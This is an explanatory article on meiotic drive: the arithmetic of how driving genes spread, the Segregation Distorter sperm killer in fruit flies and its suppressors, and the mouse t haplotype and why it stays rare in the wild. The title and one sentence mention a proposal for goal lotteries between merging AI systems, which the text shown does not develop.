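# Fair meiosis, the genes that cheat it, and whether it is a precedent for goal lotteries between merging AIs

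## How meiosis gives each gene an even chance, and what a cheat gains

Meiosis is the cell division by which sexually reproducing organisms make eggs, sperm and, in fungi, spores. It halves the number of chromosomes, so that when two of these cells fuse, the offspring has the same number as its parents. A parent has two copies of nearly every gene, and meiosis normally gives each copy a 50% chance of getting into any particular egg or sperm. Some genes, called meiotic drivers, get into more than half. Biologists have found them in plants, fungi, insects and mammals. Genes elsewhere in the genome often evolve to suppress them, and the biologist Egbert Leigh, who worked on the theory in the 1970s, named these suppressors the parliament of genes.

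Meiosis is a lottery that mostly stays fair, although any one gene could gain by biasing it. Philosophers have compared it to the veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what place they will have in it. It also bears on a proposal that AI systems with conflicting goals could merge by drawing lots for the goal their joint successor will pursue.

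### Chromosomes, alleles and the two divisions

Most sexually reproducing species carry two copies of every chromosome in their body cells, one from the mother and one from the father. A locus is a place on a chromosome, and alleles are the alternative versions of the gene found there. If a population has the alleles D and d at some locus, each member is either a homozygote, with two identical alleles (DD or dd), or a heterozygote, with two different ones (Dd). A gamete (an egg, a sperm or a fungal spore) has only one copy of each chromosome, and so one allele per locus.

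*Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance* (Okasha, 2012) explains to non-biologists how meiosis gets from two copies of each chromosome to one. First the cell copies every chromosome, so a Dd cell now holds two D's and two d's. The maternal and paternal chromosomes of each pair then line up side by side, break at the same points and swap pieces, which is called crossing over. The cell then goes through two rounds of division. Leaving crossing over aside, the first separates the members of each pair and the second separates the duplicates. This produces four cells with one copy of each chromosome, two carrying D and two carrying d.

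Crossing over often separates alleles that are far apart on a chromosome, while near neighbours mostly end up in the same gamete. Without it, a chromosome would pass intact from one generation to the next. Geneticists measure this separation by the recombination fraction, the share of gametes in which the alleles at two loci appear in a new combination. The fraction is one half for loci on different chromosomes, which are called unlinked, because each pair of chromosomes separates independently. Linked loci have a smaller fraction, close to zero for immediate neighbours. Most known drivers depend on tight linkage because, as Okasha notes, they usually consist of two tightly linked genes that work together.

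In a male, all four cells develop into sperm, so a Dd male makes D and d sperm in equal numbers. In a female animal, only one of the four becomes the egg, and the other three, called polar bodies, produce no offspring. Chance therefore decides whether a Dd female's egg carries D or d, and it carries D half the time provided that nothing about the D chromosome influences which cell becomes the egg.

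Under Mendel's law of segregation, a heterozygote puts each of its two alleles into half of its gametes, on average. Gregor Mendel inferred the law from crosses between pea plants in the 1860s, long before anyone had connected chromosomes with heredity. In his paper, translated by Abbott and Fairbanks (2016) in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*, he writes that he started from the observation that the same hybrid forms regularly reappeared whenever he crossed the same species. According to Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, the law applies at most loci in most of the sexual species whose inheritance geneticists have examined.

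### One way to gain under a fair draw

Suppose a Dd individual leaves ten working gametes, meaning gametes capable of producing offspring. If meiosis is fair, five of them carry D on average. If D affects the body in a way that raises the total to twelve, an average of six carry D, and if it lowers the total to eight, an average of four do. Because D's average share is fixed at half, D can leave more copies on average only if the individual leaves more working gametes. The same is true in a DD homozygote, where every gamete carries D and there is no other allele to displace.

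When the total rises, the rival allele d also gets six of the twelve copies, and alleles at every other locus gain in the same proportion. Okasha says that fair meiosis equalises the interests of all the genes in an organism, because a gene can benefit itself only by boosting the organism's output. Alleles have no aims, so saying that an effect is in an allele's interest means that natural selection would favour an allele with that effect.

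*R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015) opens with a quotation from the population geneticist James Crow, who called Mendelian inheritance "a magnificent invention for fairly testing genes in many combinations". The test works because transmission adds no bias of its own, so an allele becomes common if it helps its carriers and rare if it harms them. Crow added that the system is open to subversion at many points.

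### The arithmetic of drive

A driver is a gene or chromosome that gets into more than half of a heterozygote's working gametes. Let D be the driver and let k be the share of working gametes that carry it in a Dd individual. Fair meiosis means k = 1/2. Many papers use the strength of drive instead, δ = 2k − 1, which runs from 0 when meiosis is fair to 1 when all working gametes carry the driver.

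Write p for the frequency of D in the population, meaning its share of all the alleles at the locus, and q = 1 − p for the frequency of d. If mating is random, the next generation starts out with DD, Dd and dd individuals in the proportions p², 2pq and q². Write w(DD), w(Dd) and w(dd) for the average number of working gametes that each kind leaves. Then the frequency of D one generation later is

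p′ = (p²·w(DD) + 2pq·k·w(Dd)) / W,

where W is the mean output of the population:

W = p²·w(DD) + 2pq·w(Dd) + q²·w(dd).

The top line counts the gametes that carry D, which are all of those from DD individuals and a share k of those from heterozygotes. The bottom counts all gametes. Setting k to 1/2 gives the standard equation for natural selection at one locus, which Biology LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives, so drive changes only one coefficient. The model ignores chance, which can eliminate a new driver while it has only a few copies, and assumes that D drives equally in both sexes.

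Whether a rare driver spreads depends almost entirely on heterozygotes, because a rare allele hardly ever meets another copy of itself. With p tiny, p² is negligible and W is practically w(dd), which leaves p′ ≈ p·2k·w(Dd)/w(dd). The driver therefore invades when

2k·w(Dd) > w(dd).

The factor of 2 arises because a dd individual has two copies of d, so each accounts for half of its output, w(dd)/2. The single D in a heterozygote accounts for k·w(Dd). The condition compares these two numbers after multiplying both by two.

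At the other end, suppose that D has nearly taken over and d is the rare one. By the same reasoning d dwindles, and D goes to fixation (a frequency of 100%), when

2(1 − k)·w(Dd) < w(DD).

If both conditions hold, D has the advantage at every frequency and takes over completely. If only the first holds, each allele increases when it is rare, and the population settles into a stable mixture. If only the second holds, D dies out when it starts rare but spreads if something pushes it above a threshold frequency.

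### Okasha's figures

Okasha gives an example of a driver, D, that harms its carriers. A dd individual leaves 10 successful gametes, a Dd individual 9 and a DD individual 8. Of the Dd individual's 9, 6 carry D and 3 carry d, so D's share, k, is 2/3.

With fair meiosis, this allele would disappear. Each copy of D in a heterozygote would pass into 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 gametes on average, while each copy of d in a dd individual passes into 1/2 × 10 = 5. With drive, each copy of D in a heterozygote passes into 2/3 × 9 = 6 gametes, so D increases by about a fifth each generation while it is rare, even though it lowers the heterozygote's total by one gamete.

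The second condition also holds, since 2 × 1/3 × 9 = 6 is less than 8. On the same doubled scale, the average return on each allele across the individuals that carry it is 8p + 12q for D and 6p + 10q for d. The difference is 2 whatever the value of p, so D keeps spreading until it reaches fixation. It takes about forty generations to go from 1% to 99%. Okasha gives a stable mixture with D at about 0.45, but this does not follow from these figures, because the calculation counts a homozygote's whole output once for each of its two copies of the allele.

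The mean output W is 10 − 2p, so it falls as D spreads. When D reaches fixation, every individual leaves 8 gametes where its ancestors left 10. This harm persists even though D no longer gains from cheating, since there are no heterozygotes left to drive in and a DD individual transmits D to all its gametes anyway.

Now suppose the driver is more harmful in two copies, with w(DD) = 5 and everything else as before. D can still invade, because the invasion condition does not depend on w(DD) and 12 is still greater than 10. But D can no longer replace d completely, because when D is almost universal its return is about 5 and the return on d is about 6. At any frequency, the return on D is 5p + 12q and the return on d is 6p + 10q. These are equal when p = 2q, which means p = 2/3. D gains ground below that frequency and loses ground above it, so the mixture is stable. Four ninths of the population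 are then DD, four ninths Dd and one ninth dd, and the mean output is 7.33. That is more than a quarter below the original 10, and also below the 8 that everyone produced after the milder driver took over.

### How much harm a driver can get away with

The invasion condition limits how much harm a driver can do and still spread. Suppose that D cuts output by a fraction c in anyone who carries one or two copies. Since 2k = 1 + δ, the driver spreads when (1 + δ)(1 − c) > 1, a result that Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, credit to Leigh. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, reach the same condition and write it as a balance of offspring gained by drive against offspring lost through harm. The condition holds when c is less than δ/(1 + δ). A driver of the strength in Okasha's example, with δ = 1/3, can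 therefore spread while destroying up to a quarter of its carriers' output, and one that takes every gamete can spread while destroying up to half.

Real drivers usually work in only one sex, so the average of δ over the two sexes is at most 1/2, as Veller points out. If a driver harms both sexes equally, the largest fitness loss it can cause and still spread falls to a third, which is still a great deal of harm for natural selection to promote.

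When one copy does as much damage as two, a driver that can invade always goes to fixation, because the fixation condition reduces to 1 − δ < 1. A stable mixture is possible only if the damage falls mainly on individuals with two copies of the driver. Veller works with the extreme case, in which Dd individuals are as fit as dd and only DD individuals lose a fraction s of their output. If s is greater than δ, the population settles at p = δ/s. For example, a driver that kills every DD individual (s = 1) and has δ = 1/2 stabilises at a frequency of one half, where a quarter of all offspring are DD and die.

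*Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* simulated Ab10, a driving version of maize chromosome 10, under more realistic assumptions. A driver whose costs were fully recessive (absent in heterozygotes) could always invade, but it reached fixation for only about 1.5% of the parameter values tried. In nearly all the other cases, the population settled at a stable mixture of driving and normal chromosomes.

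By the same arithmetic, the drivers that biologists know about are probably not representative. A driver that does little or no harm spreads to fixation and then produces no unequal ratios to detect. One that badly harms homozygotes stays at an intermediate frequency, where breeding experiments can detect it. Okasha infers that drivers that persist without reaching fixation must be harming their carriers, and adds that nobody knows how often others have reached fixation unseen. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* that drive is more common than biologists have supposed, partly for this reason and partly because weak or suppressed drive is also easy to miss. Researchers found some drivers only by crossing two populations or species, which combined a driver common in one with unprotected chromosomes from the other.

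### Killing rivals and taking the better seat

*Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025) describes two ways a driver can get its extra share, which the value of k in the equations does not distinguish. Some drivers kill the gametes that carry the rival allele, and others get themselves preferentially into the gamete that will function. The term "meiotic drive" fits the second method better, since killing can happen after meiosis is over, but biologists have long used it for both. *Mechanisms of meiotic drive* (Zimmering and Nicoletti, 1970) already noted that the term had come to cover distortions that are not strictly meiotic.

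A chromosome can cheat by getting into the right cell where the four products of meiosis have unequal prospects, above all in females, where only one becomes the egg. A chromosome that biases its own movement during the divisions, so that it ends up on the egg's side more than half the time, displaces its rival without destroying anything, and the female makes as many eggs as before. If the driver has no side effects, w(Dd) equals w(dd) and a rare driver multiplies by 2k each generation. According to Presgraves and colleagues, Ab10 reaches about 70 to 83% of a heterozygous mother's offspring, so that factor would be between 1.4 and 1.66 on the female side alone, before counting any harm to fitness.

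Madgwick and Wolf note that killing is the most common method among the drivers discovered so far. It suits sperm and spores, where all four products of meiosis can function and a driver has no favoured position to move into. Suppose that a driver D kills a fraction x of the gametes that carry d, and that nothing makes up for the loss. The number of D gametes is the same as under fair meiosis. The heterozygote's output falls to w(dd)·(1 − x/2), k rises to 1/(2 − x), and the product 2k·w(Dd) equals w(dd) for every value of x. So a rare killer neither gains nor loses, whatever fraction it kills. A killer spreads by reducing the number of d gametes in the population, and it can kill hardly any of them while D is rare, so its advantage grows as it becomes common.

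In the simulations of fission yeast drivers in *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*, homozygotes of either kind leave four spores. When killing is complete, heterozygotes leave two, both carrying the driver (D). A D in a heterozygote accounts for two spores, the same number as each d in a dd individual. A driver that starts at a frequency of 1% rises only to 1.01% after one generation.

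A killer does much better if its carriers can spare the dead gametes. A male typically makes far more sperm than will ever meet an egg, so losing half of them may barely reduce his number of offspring. The surviving half, all carrying D, father nearly as many offspring as the full number of sperm would have. If a driver kills every rival sperm and the male's fertility drops by only a tenth, 2k·w(Dd) is 1.8 times w(dd), counting the male side alone. The equation for p′ still applies if w counts only the gametes that have a chance of producing offspring. Madgwick and Wolf build this into their model, where the deaths of rival gametes change only the proportions of D and d, and the harm to the carrier comes from the poison's side effects on all its gametes.

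## Segregation Distorter in fruit flies: a sperm killer held down by suppressors

Segregation Distorter, or SD, is a variant of chromosome 2 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome 2 passes SD to almost all his offspring, because the sperm that carry the ordinary chromosome fail. SD does not skew inheritance in females. The geneticists Laurence Sandler, Yuichiro Hiraizumi and Iris Sandler described it in 1959, after it turned up in wild flies from Madison, Wisconsin.

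Herbette, Wei and colleagues (2021) report in *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination* that 95 to 100% of such a male's offspring inherit SD if the rest of his genome does not interfere. In their own crosses, one combination of chromosomes produced 938 offspring, all with SD, and another produced 705 offspring with a k of 0.998. In comparable males without SD, 50 to 53% of offspring inherited the tracked chromosome.

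### How the sperm die

The driver gene on the SD chromosome, written Sd, is a duplicate, missing one end, of a gene called RanGAP. The normal gene encodes an enzyme that works just outside the cell nucleus and helps move proteins and some RNAs into it. The duplicate encodes a shortened protein that still works as an enzyme, but in cells about to enter meiosis, some of it ends up inside the nucleus. Biologists do not yet know how the misplaced enzyme kills sperm.

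They do know that it kills sperm whose copy of chromosome 2 has a large block of repeated DNA called Responder. The block is near the centre of the chromosome and repeats a sequence of about 120 bases, up to several thousand times. According to Herbette and colleagues, chromosomes with more than about 2,000 copies of the repeat are extremely sensitive, those with 700 to 1,000 are sensitive to varying degrees, and those with fewer than 200 are insensitive. SD chromosomes themselves have fewer than 20.

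For decades the evidence for this relationship came from natural variants and large deletions, which differ in much besides Responder. Eickbush, Rahmat and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Targeted editing of pericentromeric satellite DNA alters sensitivity to meiotic drive*, used CRISPR to edit the block itself. They started with a sensitive laboratory chromosome and made two versions missing about half of the block, one missing 88% and one with a block about 80% larger. Against a fairly weak SD chromosome, sensitivity increased with the number of copies. The version missing 88%, with about 200 copies left, escaped the weaker SD chromosomes but remained slightly sensitive to a strong one. Contrary to the overall pattern, the version with the enlarged block was less sensitive than the original to one of the SD chromosomes, perhaps because the crosses had accidentally introduced a suppressor.

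The damage shows after meiosis, when 64 immature sperm develop together in a bundle. Each nucleus replaces nearly all of its histones, the proteins its DNA is wound around, with other proteins called protamines, and shrinks into a compact needle shape. In males whose ordinary chromosome had a very large Responder block, Herbette and colleagues saw about half of the nuclei take up too little protamine. These nuclei stayed too large and lost their shape, and the testis discarded them when the bundle separated into individual sperm. A fluorescent probe for Responder confirmed that the failing nuclei carried the large block.

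The same process looked much milder in another combination, which had a less sensitive target. Many of the nuclei with the target took up protamine almost normally and reached the organ where the male stores sperm. But their DNA was still badly packed, and hardly any of them produced offspring (k was 0.998 in this combination). Herbette and colleagues propose that above roughly 2,000 copies, the packing defect is severe enough to trigger a checkpoint that removes the sperm early, while sperm with fewer copies get through and fail later.

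### Why Sd needs an insensitive Responder beside it

The cells that contain the misplaced enzyme have not yet gone through meiosis, so they still hold both versions of chromosome 2 and give rise to both SD sperm and sperm with the ordinary chromosome. SD sperm survive only because their chromosome has too few Responder repeats to be a target; the Sd gene itself gives them no protection.

A chromosome with Sd and a sensitive Responder kills the sperm that carry it. If the male's other chromosome is insensitive, the sperm with Sd die and the others live, so k for the Sd chromosome falls below one half. If the other chromosome is sensitive too, both kinds of sperm are targets, so Sd loses its advantage and the male loses fertility. Geneticists call chromosomes with this combination "suicide" chromosomes (Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues, 2009, *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation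 Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*).

Recombination can produce suicide chromosomes, which carry both Sd and a sensitive Responder. If a female has one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome, a fraction r of her eggs with Sd will carry this combination, where r is the recombination fraction between the two loci. If the loci were unlinked, half of the Sd copies passing through such females would end up on suicide chromosomes in one generation. A two-part driver can therefore spread only if recombination between its parts is rare enough for the gain from drive to exceed this loss.

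Sd and Responder sit on either side of the centromere, the point where the chromosome attaches to the machinery that moves it during cell division. Crossing over is rare in that region. Most SD chromosomes also have inversions, stretches in which the order of the genes is reversed, and these largely prevent recombination with a chromosome in the normal order. The inversions keep Sd together with its insensitive Responder and with several other loci that strengthen drive. But they also let harmful mutations build up, because they suppress recombination.

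These additions can matter a great deal. In the 2009 study, Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues screened 452 lines of flies from across Africa and found 12 SD chromosomes. Two had no inversions, and this type had little or no transmission advantage. The other ten had the same pair of overlapping inversions, and their type drove perfectly. They were also identical at every site the team sequenced along 39% of the chromosome's length, so they descend from a recent common ancestor whose copies had spread across the continent. SD remained rare overall, so the new type spread mainly by replacing older SD chromosomes.

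### Small RNAs and two ways to drive

SD chromosomes with the same Sd gene and the same target can also differ in how they kill. In *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two strong drivers, SD-Mad and SD-5, which have different inversions. Cells copy Responder DNA into RNA and cut most of that RNA into pieces 23 to 30 bases long. Small RNAs of this kind help control how cells package repeated DNA, so they were a plausible link between Responder and the packing failure.

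Males with SD-Mad had about half as much small RNA from Responder in their testes as males with a similar number of repeats but no driver. When the team deleted only the Sd duplicate from SD-Mad, drive almost disappeared, with k falling to 0.54, and the small RNAs returned to near their normal level. Males with SD-5 had no such shortage, although SD-5 drives just as strongly.

A shortage of Responder RNA that accompanies drive could be a side effect of dying sperm, so Edvalson and colleagues also tested whether raising the amount of this RNA would rescue the sperm. They first removed a gene called *kipferl*, which roughly doubled Responder RNA in the testes and lowered the k of SD-Mad from about 0.975 to 0.815. But removing *kipferl* also raises RNA from other repeats, and it slightly lowered the k of SD-5, from about 1 to 0.94. For a more specific test, they inserted three copies of the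 Responder repeat into another part of chromosome 2 that produces many small RNAs. This weakened SD-Mad but had no effect on SD-5.

In the second experiment, the insertion originally included a fluorescent marker gene, and it had no effect on drive until the team cut the marker out. They suspect that the marker altered the kind of RNA the insertion produced, but they did not establish this.

They propose that a large block of repeats needs a matching supply of small RNAs to be packaged properly in developing sperm, and that SD-Mad reduces this supply. SD-Mad would be unaffected because it has almost no repeats to package. This is still a hypothesis, and it can't fully explain SD, because SD-5 kills sperm without lowering the supply. Edvalson and colleagues think that SD-Mad and SD-5 have different helper loci trapped in their inversions. Because of such differences, a suppressor that stops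 one SD chromosome may fail against another.

### Rare in every population

SD occurs in nearly all wild populations of *D. melanogaster*, usually at a frequency of 1 to 5%. The estimate from the African lines was 1.3 to 2.7%, depending on whether each line had one copy or two. These frequencies are far below the 50% or so, or more, that Veller's model, in which a single copy does no harm, would predict from the strength of SD's drive. *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter* (Wong and Holman, 2019) reports that many drivers are much rarer than simple models predict.

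SD is rare partly because it harms flies with one copy. Males lose sperm, and some of the mutations that build up in the inversions are harmful even in a single dose. Many males with two SD chromosomes are sterile. But SD could also be rare because few sperm are vulnerable to it. Most ordinary chromosomes may have lost their Responder repeats, or suppressors elsewhere in the genome may protect the sperm.

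### Ninety strains from North Carolina

Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish between these last two possibilities in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*. They posted the preprint in October 2025, and *Genetics* published the paper in 2026, according to an editorial by Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*. The team examined 90 inbred strains with sequenced genomes from the Drosophila Genetic Reference Panel, whose strains descend from wild flies caught in Raleigh, North Carolina.

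Repeated DNA is hard to count, so they estimated the number of Responder copies from existing genome sequences, from the amount of a matching probe that stuck to each strain's DNA, and by a PCR method that measures how much of a sequence is present. The averages were 946, 1,355 and 1,782 copies, but the order of the strains from fewest copies to most was broadly similar across the three methods. Only two strains appeared to have fewer than 100 copies, and only in the estimate from genome sequences, but both were also almost immune in the crosses, with k below 0.56. The other 88 had enough copies to be targets, so loss of Responder cannot explain why SD is rare in this population.

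To measure suppression, the team crossed every strain, in both directions, to flies with an SD-Mad chromosome marked with a mutation that curls the wings. A son gets his X chromosome from his mother, so when the mother came from the tested strain, the sons had that strain's X. When she came from the SD stock, they had an X known to lack suppressors. In both cases the sons had one SD-Mad chromosome and one chromosome 2 from the tested strain. The team mated 5 to 10 sons of each kind and counted how many offspring had SD. Without suppressors k was 1.0, and the team took a value below 0.9 as evidence of suppression.

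With their own X chromosome, 74 of the 88 sensitive strains (84%) kept k below 0.9, and 51 (58%) did so with the X from the SD stock. (The preprint's abstract gives 52 of 90, which matches neither count.) The resistance of those 51 strains must come from other chromosomes. When the team transferred single chromosomes into a new background, six of nine second chromosomes and three of seven third chromosomes reduced drive, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the second chromosomes may have had a moderately sensitive Responder. The number of Responder copies still correlated strongly with k across the strains, so the 74 and the 51 probably include some strains that owe part of their resistance to a smaller Responder.

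The evidence for suppressors on the X does not have this weakness, because both kinds of son had the same Responder. In 46 strains, drive was significantly weaker when the sons had the strain's own X, and in 39 of these k differed by more than 0.1. No strain showed signs of a suppressor on the Y. In *Meiotic drive in natural populations of Drosophila melanogaster 9*, Hartl (1970) had found a similar pattern in Madison, with suppressors on 85% of X chromosomes and none on the Y. The X may look richer in suppressors than it is, because a male has only one X and any suppressor on it shows its effect. The crosses could detect suppressors on other chromosomes only if a single copy was enough to weaken drive.

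Chang and colleagues then tried to locate one strong suppressor, on the X of a strain called RAL256. They made 239 X chromosomes, each a different mixture of this X and an unprotected one, and measured k for each. Most values clustered around 0.55 or 1.0, as expected if a single locus causes most of the suppression. That locus lies in a stretch of about 350,000 bases with 88 genes. The stretch is next to or overlaps the region where *Analysis of a Strong Suppressor of Segregation Distorter in Drosophila melanogaster* (Temin 2020) had placed a suppressor from a laboratory strain. None of the DNA variants that might mark the RAL256 suppressor occurred in more than half of the 39 strains with a strong X-linked effect, so the population must have other X-linked suppressors as well.

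SD males with the RAL256 suppressor had an average of 225 offspring, compared with 104 for SD males without it. The suppressor saves sperm that SD would have destroyed, so natural selection should favour it wherever SD is present, even though it lies on a different chromosome from both Sd and Responder.

Insensitive targets are rare and suppressors are abundant, so Chang and colleagues conclude that suppression and the harm SD does to its carriers together keep SD rare. They suggest that losing Responder is a poor defence in the long run because the repeats may be useful to the fly. The evidence that the repeats are useful is thin, because it comes from an X-ray deletion that, as Eickbush and colleagues point out, also removed a large piece of neighbouring DNA. If the repeats are useful, a chromosome that lost them would have an advantage while SD was killing sperm but would lose that advantage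 once suppressors had become common.

The evidence is strong that most ordinary chromosomes in Raleigh remain good targets for SD. The evidence that suppressors keep SD from spreading is less direct, because nobody has removed them from a population to see whether SD then spreads. The crosses also used only one SD chromosome, originally from Wisconsin, and a strain that resists it may not resist others. Chang and colleagues think the variety of SD chromosomes in the United States may explain why the Raleigh population has so many different suppressors. They also cite a survey that found suppressors at high frequency in Texas populations without any SD. Those suppressors either outlasted an SD chromosome that has since disappeared or became common for some other reason, so the abundance of suppressors in Raleigh does not by itself prove that SD caused them to spread.

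## The t haplotype in house mice: linked cheats that recombination cannot separate

The t haplotype is a variant of one end of chromosome 17 in the house mouse, *Mus musculus*. A haplotype is a set of alleles that lie on one chromosome and pass to offspring together. Males with one t and one normal chromosome 17 pass t to about 90% or more of their offspring, while females pass it to half. Like SD in fruit flies, t disables the sperm that carry the normal chromosome. But t has several genes that harm these sperm, spread over about two fifths of the chromosome, and wild mice seem to have almost no suppressors of it.

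Geneticists discovered t through its effect on mouse tails. Bennett's *Population Genetics of T/t Complex Mutations* traces the work to 1927, when Dobrovolskaia-Zavadskaia described a mutation, T, that shortens the tail. Mice with T on one copy of chromosome 17 and t on the other have no tail, so crosses with T revealed a haplotype that ordinary carriers show no sign of.

### Several distorters and one responder

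The genes that do the damage are called distorters. Presgraves and colleagues count at least four, which evolved independently. They act through an enzyme called SMOK, which controls how a sperm's tail beats. One distorter boosts a signal that switches SMOK on, and another weakens a signal that restrains it. Both leave SMOK too active, so the sperm swims badly. The effects add up, according to *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus*, and each extra distorter raises the share of offspring that inherit t.

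The distorters impair t sperm as well as normal sperm, because RNA and proteins pass through bridges between developing sperm cells. The t sperm recover because another gene on the haplotype, the responder, encodes an altered form of SMOK that counteracts the overactivity. This protein stays in the cell that made it, as *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* explains. A carrier male therefore produces equal numbers of t and normal sperm, but the t sperm swim better and usually reach the egg first.

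A drug can compensate for the missing responder. The distorters act through signalling proteins including RAC1, and in *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa*, a RAC1 inhibitor restored forward swimming in the normal sperm of carrier males. At the right dose, normal and t-carrying sperm swam equally well.

### Five inversions

As with SD, recombination could separate the distorters from the responder and produce suicide chromosomes, but inversions prevent most recombination there. Swanepoel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisition of ampliconic sequences marks a selfish mouse t-haplotype*, assembled the sequence of one t haplotype from embryonic stem cells with two copies of it. They found five inversions relative to the normal chromosome, across a region of about 41 million bases. Three arose on t and two on the normal chromosome, but all of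 them prevent crossing over between t and the normal chromosome.

Crossovers still occur in about one in 500 to 1,000 offspring, and they produce partial t haplotypes, which drive less strongly if they lack the responder or some of the distorters. Kelemen and Vicoso found in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver* (2017) that normal sequence has replaced large sections of t, probably through rare recombination. They also found that t has more protein-changing mutations than the normal chromosome, especially in the sections that have not recombined recently. This fits the build-up of harmful mutations on SD chromosomes, where inversions also prevent recombination.

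The haplotype has also gained many extra copies of genes active in developing sperm. To test whether these contribute to drive, Swanepoel and colleagues deleted a block of 1.8 million bases containing several such gene families. Transmission fell from 97.5% to 95.1%. The evidence is weak because it comes from three males with the deletion and four without, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.039). Three other males with an intact t but a different genetic background transmitted it to 96.3% of their offspring, which was not significantly different from the rate for males with the deletion.

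### What carriers pass on, and what two copies cost

Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured transmission in laboratory-born descendants of wild Swiss mice. Carrier males mated with normal females passed t to 89.7% of 175 offspring. Carrier females mated with normal males passed it to 51.8% of 203 offspring, which is consistent with fair meiosis.

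Biologists know of at least 16 variants of t. Most have a recessive lethal mutation, so an embryo with two copies of the same variant dies before birth. An embryo with two variants that have different lethal mutations survives, because each variant supplies the working gene that the other lacks. Males with two such variants are sterile.

Lindholm and colleagues examined the mothers' wombs for scars left by embryos. When both parents were carriers, many more embryos died, and litters were about 40% smaller at birth. Mothers did not make up for the loss by producing more embryos; they had about 7.6 whatever the cross.

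### How common a lethal driver should be

Two copies of t are lethal, so it can never reach fixation. Counting eggs and sperm gives the frequency at which it should settle, assuming that mice mate at random in a large population, each female mates with one male, and carriers are otherwise as fit as normal mice.

Let H be the share of adults that carry t. Females transmit it fairly, so a share H/2 of eggs carry t. Males transmit it at rate k, so a share kH of working sperm carry it. An embryo gets t from both parents with probability kH²/2, and dies. It gets t from exactly one parent with probability

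(H/2)(1 − kH) + kH(1 − H/2) = H/2 + kH − kH².

Dividing by the share of embryos that survive gives the proportion of carriers in the next generation:

H′ = (H/2 + kH − kH²) / (1 − kH²/2).

While t is rare, the squared terms are negligible and H grows by a factor of 1/2 + k per generation, or 1.4 if k = 0.9. It stops growing when H′ = H. Dividing both sides by H and rearranging gives (1 − H)² = 1/k − 1, and therefore

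H = 1 − √(1/k − 1).

With fair meiosis (k = 1/2), H is zero and the lethal haplotype disappears. With k = 0.9, the square root is 1/3, so two thirds of adults should be carriers. A fifth of all embryos would then die because they inherited two copies.

### Too few carriers in the wild

Surveys of wild mice find far fewer carriers than predicted. The earliest figures were the highest. *Studies of the genetic variability in populations of wild house mice* (Dunn, 1957) suggested that as many as 50% of mice might be carriers in most populations. *Low Frequency of Mouse T Haplotypes in Wild Populations* (Ardlie and Silver, 1996) put the usual range at 15 to 25%, compared with a prediction of about 75%, which corresponds to a k of 0.94. In 1998 Ardlie and Silver reported t in only 6.2% of 3,263 mice from 63 populations in the United States, Australia and Europe. A Danish survey of 1,068 mice, published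 in 2003, found it in 12%.

Suppressors could explain the gap if they weakened drive enough. According to the formula, k would have to be between 0.58 and 0.64 for 15 to 25% of adults to be carriers. But carrier males from wild populations usually transmit t at a rate of 0.9 or more, and Ardlie and Silver concluded that suppressors do not account for t's rarity.

Another early idea was that t keeps disappearing by chance. Mice tend to breed in small family groups, and a small group can easily lose t, after which only an immigrant can bring it back. Lewontin and Dunn (1960), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of a Polymorphism in the House Mouse*, therefore simulated small populations instead of relying on equations for an infinite one. Hartl (1970), in *Analysis of a general population genetic model of meiotic drive*, agreed that the equations give only a rough approximation for mice. But a little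 migration between groups cancels the effect, and later simulations matched the observed frequencies only within an implausibly narrow range of group sizes and migration rates. The later modellers suggested that there may be no stable low frequency, and that t is either common in a population or absent, except in populations moving from one state to the other.

### A barn near Zurich

The most detailed field evidence comes from a 72-square-metre farm building near Zurich, where biologists released 12 wild mice, four of them carriers, in 2002. They provided food and nest boxes, and the mice could come and go through holes in the walls. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues tested 2,177 pups born over five and a half years (*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population*, 2011). About 48% of the first 50 adults were carriers, but by the summer of 2008 the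 estimate had fallen to 9%. The decline was uneven, and Lindholm and colleagues found that carriers made up 65% of the adult males in 2005, close to the predicted two thirds.

The 2011 study proposed polyandry as the explanation. When a female mates with more than one male, sperm from the different males compete for her eggs. Several other explanations fail for this population. Inbreeding did not increase, and the mice moved around the building too freely to form isolated groups. Carriers were not dying young either, since carrier females lived longer than normal ones and males of both kinds survived equally well.

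A carrier male is at a disadvantage in this competition because most of his non-t sperm don't work. With k = 0.9, he has about 56% as many working sperm as a normal male. If only sperm numbers mattered, he would father about 36% of the offspring when competing with one normal male. In the 2011 model, a disadvantage of this size reduced the proportion of carriers by only about a fifth, even when every female mated with two males. Polyandry can explain the decline only if each t sperm is also less likely to fertilize an egg than a normal male's sperm.

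Laboratory matings suggest that males carrying the t haplotype are poor sperm competitors. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, cite an experiment with 57 matings in which carriers fathered only 11.3% of offspring when competing with a normal male. The responder seems to rescue t sperm only partly. According to *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*, carriers do no better by mating first, which usually helps male house mice.

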